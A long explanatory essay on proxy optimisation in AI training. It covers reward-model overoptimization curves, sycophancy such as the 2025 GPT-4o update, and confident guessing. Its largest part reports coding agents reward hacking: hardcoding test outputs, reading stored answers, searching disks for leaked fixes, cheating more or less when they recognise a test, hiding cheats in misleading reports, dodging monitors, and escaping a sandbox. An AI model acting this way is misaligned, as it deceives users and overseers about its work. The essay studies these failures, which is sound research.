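where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the new model than under the old one, then averages over the new model's answers. For example, suppose a model flattered the user in 10% of its answers before training and in 50% afterwards. Counting only whether an answer flatters, the divergence is

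0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.

The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained mostly on answers like those of the starting model. Its scores become less reliable as answers differ more from those.

### Two gaps between the goal and the score

The score can be wrong because people approve of an answer that does not serve them well, or because the reward model mispredicts what people would approve of.

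Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that was trained on human judgements and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked for a similar gap between the goal and approval in chatbots. They told one version of a model to put accuracy above agreement and left another version as it was. When a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time and the ordinary one 60%. But in two studies with about 400 people in total, participants found the accurate version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy. The participants were discussing opinions and drafting emails, not checking facts, so they may have disliked its manner more than its accuracy. Even so, a reward model trained on their ratings would have learned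 to give that version lower scores.

The reward model differs from human approval because it generalises from a limited set of comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in that set, it may learn to reward length itself. Collecting more comparisons helps reduce this difference, but it doesn't correct for people preferring the wrong answer.

### A reward model that stood in for people

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure what happens when developers optimise too hard for a reward model's score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth instead. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the results.

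They then optimised the answers against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to the same request and the proxy picks its favourite. This requires no further training of the model that writes the answers. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

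The researchers measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Under both methods the gold score first rose with distance and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

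Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a score of βd. The table uses invented values of α = 1 for both methods, β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| Distance d | Samples needed for best of n | True score, best of n | True score, reinforcement learning |
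|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.23 |
| 6 | impractical | – | 0.62 |
| 8 | impractical | – | −0.32 |

With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = 2, and going further would soon require too much computation to lower the score much. With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at 1.36, at about d = 2.7, but training can continue past that point until the model is worse than when it started. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement throughout.

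In the first section's example of a foundation choosing projects, harder selection always helped because the measurement error was independent of quality and followed a bell curve. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone cannot explain a falling gold score. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause a decline.

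### What larger reward models changed

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the invented example, reducing the reinforcement learning β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise the top score from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance.

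The size of the model being trained mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable model might have found the proxy's errors sooner. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

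The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They expected more from collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose a developer covers a distance of 4 in two rounds of 2, with a new reward model for the second. In the example above, the total would be 2 × 1.31 = 2.62, compared with 1.23 for a single round of 4. This assumes that the second reward model is as good as the first and that progress adds up across rounds. The experiment tested neither assumption.

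The experiment treats the gold model as infallible, so it also leaves out the gap between the goal and approval. Yet the gold model misjudges an answer in one of the experiment's own examples, a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it chose one about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a long-winded answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

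### Later work on the curves

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, so overoptimization is still a problem without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

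√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation cannot add much and may do harm. More data raises this limit slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

Optimising a proxy does not always raise true quality at first and then lower it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. It ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Other proxies can do harm from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions raised its proxy reward from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were on average 86 words longer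 and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 the gap between the goal and human approval affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

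OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more flattering. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time.

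Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not looking specifically for flattery, and none of OpenAI's launch checks tested for it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impression and launched the model.

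The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to training. Users' approval could not have revealed whether the model had learned to earn approval without being more helpful. The expert testers' impressions were closer to a held-out test because the model had not been trained on them.

The problem was clear after two days of wider use. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It later added tests for flattery to its launch process and said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or poor behaviour, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some new versions with volunteers first.

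### How much of the flattery comes from approval

OpenAI's account suggests a simple explanation: people like agreement, so training on approval produces flattery. Two studies from late 2026 make this less certain.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons between answers. In two of them, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time. In the third, which sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values, the figure was about 52%. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right, but in one collection people also clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Even a weak preference can matter, because reinforcement learning can amplify whatever the reward model has learned.

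*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure flattery in three small open models after each training stage. In all nine comparisons, at least 92% of the flattery found after preference training was already present before it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, occurred in one model during a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that can be checked automatically.

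These results are evidence that training on approval is not the only source of flattery, but they do not rule out an indirect effect. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and the small models may have learned to flatter by imitating those answers. The GPT-4o update was also a different situation, because OpenAI added a new approval signal to an already popular product.

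### Flattery in current models

Chatbots side with people seeking advice more often than other people do. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study published in *Science* in March 2026 that gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. Human respondents told the person asking that they had acted rightly 39% of the time, and the rate for the models was 49 percentage points higher. In a related experiment with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more, a clear case of approval rising while the advice got worse.

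In the broadest recent measurement, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports that a Stanford study found that flattery had grown, although the newest models had almost stopped inventing references. The two studies may measure different kinds of flattery, but neither found a decline.

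Users' preferences may limit how much these models flatter. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people talked to a model instructed to flatter more than usual and rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain also found that extra flattery did not improve ratings. People seem to dislike getting less flattery than they are used to, but not to want more.

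### Confident guessing

Training on human approval can also reward answers that sound confident. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the features that a reward model easily learns to favour. A rater who does not know the answer may prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance. Any test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one also rewards guessing, so approval is not the only possible cause of confident guesses.

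*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong guesses. A model's index is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, and declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. A model with a probability p of being right therefore gains 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half.

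By this measure, models have improved a great deal. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best scored 13. By around September 2026 the best score was 44, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test. Much of the improvement came from models knowing more. The highest accuracy rose from 57% around April to 67% around September. In October Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, so later scores can't be compared with these.

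Progress in reducing guessing is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Around April 2026, the lowest rates were 17% and 22% for two versions of Grok 4.20 and 25% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. None of these models was among the three most accurate.

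The hallucination rate would itself be a poor target. The lowest rate in the September results was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question that is hard for it, and a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

### Why these models are useful anyway

Despite these faults, chatbots trained partly on approval have become very useful. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026, although popularity is itself a form of approval and so is weak evidence of usefulness.

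Conlon and Schwardmann provide better evidence, because they measured people's decisions. They gave 1,500 participants economic tasks such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Participants apparently used the helpful information and discounted some of the flattery. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected flattering advice to push people further apart.

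The advice still corrected people at the usual level of flattery, but this benefit largely disappeared with the extra-flattering version, where the two groups no longer moved significantly closer together.

The experiment compared chatbots with no chatbot, so it does not isolate the effect of training on approval. Much of a model's knowledge comes from predicting text, and developers reward correctness as well as popularity. In the gold-model experiment, which did isolate the effect of optimising a learned proxy, the true score rose substantially before it fell. Moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy can therefore be much better than none. OpenAI's response in 2025 is consistent with this, because the version it restored had also gone through reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals.

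It is hard to know when to stop training. The reward model's score does not show when the quality of the answers peaks, and user ratings cannot show it if users like the flaw. Developers need another way to judge the answers, such as having experts check them against the facts. In programming and mathematics, automatic tests can do some of this checking, and developers increasingly use the test results as the reward.

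## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

In the boat race mentioned in the first section, a 2016 experiment, OpenAI trained an AI system to play the game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the company assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the system instead found a lagoon where the boat could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

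That system had no general knowledge of races, so it could not have known that it was defeating the purpose of one. Today's coding agents are language models that write files and run programs on their own, and they can usually explain what a user wants. When such an agent passes its tests without doing the job, it may have misunderstood its instructions or understood and disregarded them.

### How a test result becomes a reward

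*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually turn automatic tests into a reward. They take a public software project, find a bug that somebody has already fixed, and restore the project to its state before the fix. The agent receives a description of the bug and tries to repair it. Developers then run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and the agent earns its reward if its version passes. No person has to judge the work, so training can cover far more attempts than people could read, and a confident tone, which can win over a human rater, doesn't affect the result.

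The goal is software that does what the user needs, and the proxy is the test result. Tests cover only some of the ways people will use a program. An agent with access to a computer can sometimes access the tests as well. It can delete a failing test, write code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected outputs, or make the program exit early with a success code. If the finished answer is stored on the computer, the agent can copy it.

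People use "reward hacking" both for tricks that training reinforces and for cheating by a finished model. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that these are separate problems. During training, the algorithm reinforces a trick because the scoring procedure rewards it. A finished model gets no reward for cheating on a user's task, and may do so because of a habit from training or because it misread the task. Most of the evidence below comes from finished models.

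### What METR found in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model before its release. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of mainly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea.

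In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote code that found this answer in the computer's memory and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to measure the running time, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

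Clearer instructions made little difference. METR added various sentences to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which reproduces the results, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. That difference could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly did not stop the cheating. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

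METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in this way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

METR found these cases by reading records of individual runs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far passing tests overstates a program's quality. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete piece of software from a written specification. The programs range from about 1,500 lines of code, for one that reads JSON data, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system.

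Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the validation tests, which check one feature at a time. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine those features as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and another that it can group rows. A held-out test then asks for both in a single query. The held-out tests add nothing that the specification does not already require, and a reference version of each program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

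Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several Chinese models. In each run, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for a new revision. Two of the three outer programs used the visible score to choose which version to keep or develop further.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, so those scores hardly distinguished good software from bad. The held-out scores varied widely, and the gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for longer programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation,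 though, because some short programs have features that interact in complicated ways and some long ones divide easily into parts.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap reached zero. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the result is about ability more than parameter count.

In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to get the correct output of each visible test program and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program it received in the table and returned the stored output, so it could not handle programs outside the visible tests.

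| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| An earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| A database whose features did not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |

Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the run, but the outer program discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. The selection procedure therefore partly caused the worse program to be chosen, and it would have made the same choice however honestly the agent had written either version.

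Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts failed when a query combined them, as in the database above. Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in the gap but say that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. Limited skill could explain them, because a weak programmer would also do better on single features than on combinations, and stronger models have smaller gaps. For a user, the gap is still proxy failure, because a program can get a nearly perfect score and not work, but the gap doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

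*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examined cheating more directly, using tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, training with reinforcement learning increased the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### More tests and more attempts

Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by showing the agent tests that combine features, with mixed results. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, because the agent now had a reason to make its features work together. For the compiler, it rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests on closely connected code. It barely changed on several other tasks.

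Giving agents more attempts did not reliably help either. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Zhao and colleagues then used the faster programs in training a whole AI model. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training. Between the 10th and 100th optimisation steps, the gap between success on the visible measure and success in real use widened from 26.4 to 57.8 points. As with the reward models in the last section, continued optimisation raised the proxy much more than the goal.

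Human supervision narrowed the gap but did not close it. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, with more than 900 test programs as a guide. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on programs that a compiler should reject because they contain errors, such as a text value where a number belongs. The 900 test programs were all valid, so neither the agent nor its supervisors had a reason to check how the compiler handled invalid ones, much as car makers had no reason to reinforce the passenger's side. Half of the 299 held-out tests came from the same collection that had guided the work, so the gap might have been larger on an entirely new set.

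Held-out tests are less useful for catching obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems where they could easily edit the tests or store the answers. A language model that read their code detected clear cases very well, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. A reader can recognise a table of stored answers at a glance, but might not notice a fault that appears only when several features of a 50,000-line program interact.

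### Searching for an existing fix

Gui tested a different way around the task, finding the official solution instead of working one out. Software projects keep a history of every change, and a careless developer may give an agent a copy of the project whose history still contains the later fix. According to Gui, the coding company Cursor found that one leading model had retrieved most of its successful answers on a benchmark this way, and that the model's score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

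Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, after removing the projects' later history and blocking network access. Each model attempted each task three times. Nearly every model searched for an existing solution, although none was available. The searches typically began after an honest attempt had stalled. Some agents looked for later changes in the project history, then searched its raw storage for deleted changes, and finally searched the rest of the disk. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none searched on two of the easier ones.

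Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. The only behaviour Gui recorded from it was checking installed software, on a task where that was part of the job. The other eight models came from Chinese developers. Gui did not test OpenAI's models because they were incompatible with the test software.

Gui interprets the searches as a shortcut that models learned in badly prepared training environments, which would explain why they searched even where nothing was available. An engineer fixing a bug at work would be sensible to look for an existing fix and use it, but the same search defeats the purpose of an exam. Gui allows for legitimate checking by counting routine inspection of the project history as honest. Searching the whole disk is harder to defend, since on a real user's computer it could expose passwords and unrelated projects.

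### Cheating rates in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on safety tests. One of its measures is the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

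The rates below for OpenAI's two models and Google's two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The other rates come from a news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
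| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best models now seem to cheat much less than o3 did on METR's research tasks. Gui also concludes that recent Claude models no longer search for leaked fixes, which users reported them doing in 2025. But Gray Swan and METR used different tasks, so their figures don't form a trend, and the wide range in the table shows that some widely available models still cheat.

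A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios but in about 30% on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs. Goodhart Labs builds environments that tempt agents to cheat, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

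A falling rate of cheating could mean that models cheat less overall, or only when they appear to be observed. A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell that it is being tested. If it also behaves differently as a result, this is test recognition, as in Volkswagen's diesels.

Some models work out without being told that they are being tested, and in one of Gui's runs this led to more cheating. A DeepSeek model looking for a Linux fix wrote in its reasoning that this was "a benchmark setup". It then guessed that whoever built the benchmark might have left the answer in the copied project, and looked there.

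The Goodhart Labs researcher peralice found the opposite effect in Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt agents, peralice added one sentence to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

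If Fable 5.2 can also infer on its own that a test concerns its behaviour, its score on that test will understate how often it cheats elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that it can, because the researcher told it. The sentence the researcher used may also have worked as an instruction, since an agent that learns someone is measuring its behaviour could reasonably conclude that the method matters as well as the result. The researcher calls the work very tentative and has dropped the original title, which described the model as paranoid.

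Fable 5.2 had an average cheating rate of about 10% on the Goodhart Labs benchmark, the lowest of any model, and it hardly cheated at all on most environments. At first peralice mistook several of the remaining cases for errors by the automatic grader, because the agent's account of its work sounded honest. peralice then found that the numbers in the account differed from those in the code, which hid what the solution really did. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark, so its low average may partly reflect its skill at recognising environments built to catch cheating.

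Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train models on them. A model can still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

### Penalties can hide cheating

Developers can train a model not to cheat by having a second model, called a monitor, read its work and reduce the reward when it detects a cheat. METR warned in 2025 that this also rewards cheating the monitor misses. OpenAI had already found that models trained this way sometimes switched to cleverer cheats.

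In a hypothetical example, passing a test earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and the monitor replaces the reward with −1 when it detects cheating.

| Approach to a hard task | Chance of passing | Chance that the monitor objects | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Crude cheat | 100% | 95% | −0.9 |
| Subtle cheat | 100% | 10% | 0.8 |

Training will discourage the crude cheat but favour the subtle one over honest work. If a model switched entirely from crude to subtle cheating, the cheating rate reported by the monitor would fall from 95% to 10%, although every run would still involve cheating. If a better monitor caught 40% of subtle cheats, their average reward would fall to 0.2, below the reward for honest work.

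METR preferred to use the monitor's findings to repair the faulty test, so that the trick stops working. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose another use in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When their monitor detects a cheat, the training algorithm confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. This can also remove some cheats the monitor missed, perhaps because they rely on the same learned behaviour. So far the researchers have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

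### From cheating to other misbehaviour

METR thought that most of the cheating it saw was fairly harmless, because agents described it openly and the resulting code failed in obvious ways. InternetUA reports a later, more serious case, in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

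A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating that did little harm. The model then also cheated in situations where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers regard this as limited evidence, partly because the model may have recognised the situations as tests.

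Anthropic studied the question under more realistic conditions in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks the company had used to train its own models and that they knew could be cheated. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and sabotage research code, although nobody had trained it to do either.

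The researchers then changed the instructions during training to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely failed to appear. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to disregard rules in general, and that permission to cheat prevents this because the model is no longer breaking a rule. The damage would then come partly from the conflict between the instructions and the reward. However, the researchers had given the model the knowledge it needed to cheat, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but gives little indication of how often models learn to do so in ordinary training.

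### Ambiguous instructions

If permission matters this much, it also matters whether an agent that appears to cheat had reason to think its method was allowed. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that simple changes to the prompt could considerably alter several models' results, and concluded that such tests are noisy and easy to game. It also found that o3 often cheated even when told not to.

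A chess experiment from November 2026 is stronger evidence of ambiguity. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays against a strong chess program. Astra was told in the prompt that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The computer had a chess engine, software that plays far better than any person. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and did not mention the engine in its final report.

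Hoang then added a short file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out with its own knowledge and reasoning. In five new games, Astra read the file, did not use the engine, and lost every time. Hoang also tried 41 other wordings and tested the most promising ones in ten more games each. Just replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

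These results are hard to reconcile with the view that Astra would do anything to win, since it did not use the engine when the prompt ruled it out, even though it was then almost certain to lose. Developers train such models to use tools, and a model could count those tools as part of its ability. It is more troubling that Astra did not mention the engine, but nobody had asked it to describe its method. The results come from one model and one game, and the definition was so detailed that it was close to a ban.

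Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objected that a user has to know in advance what a model will do. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings and count which worked, but someone who gives an agent a real task gets one attempt and may not notice that an instruction has a second reading. This supports treating ambiguity as a safety problem too, but the remedy differs. Better wording can prevent a misunderstanding, whereas o3 kept cheating after METR made its intention explicit.

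### A colleague's accepted shortcut

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions clearly forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test. Working alone, agents based on one OpenAI model broke this rule 7% of the time.

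Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code, with a label on each entry showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models.

Agents seem to have copied the cheat partly because its acceptance looked like permission. Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated, though they had seen no one else do so. Among agents who saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The rule was the same for both groups, but the added sentence appeared to contradict it. Among agents shown an accepted cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a further line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied the cheat after it had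 lost its approval, so the example probably also contributed by showing them how to pass.

Detecting cheats was therefore not enough to prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if the cheat had no label. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

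Cheating carried over to new work only in some conditions. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat the first time, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' unlabelled code. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

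Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every problem contained a faulty test, so the figures don't indicate how often cheating would start in a company's own teams of agents. They do show that a model could resist the pressure to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on the Goodhart Labs benchmark, but in these experiments it saw the same accepted cheat as the other models and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

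## What mathematics says about optimising a proxy

Carmakers who designed for better crash ratings also made their cars safer for drivers, while models trained too far on a reward model's score got worse. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which each outcome should occur. Further optimisation is harmless while the goal keeps rising with the proxy, useless once the goal stops rising, and harmful once the goal starts to fall. Even then, the goal may still be above its starting level.

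### Proxies that can be gamed

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A deterministic policy always does the same thing in the same situation, while a stochastic one chooses at random with set probabilities. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a goal hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

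J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_goal(π′) < J_goal(π),

where J is a policy's average total reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never reduce the goal.

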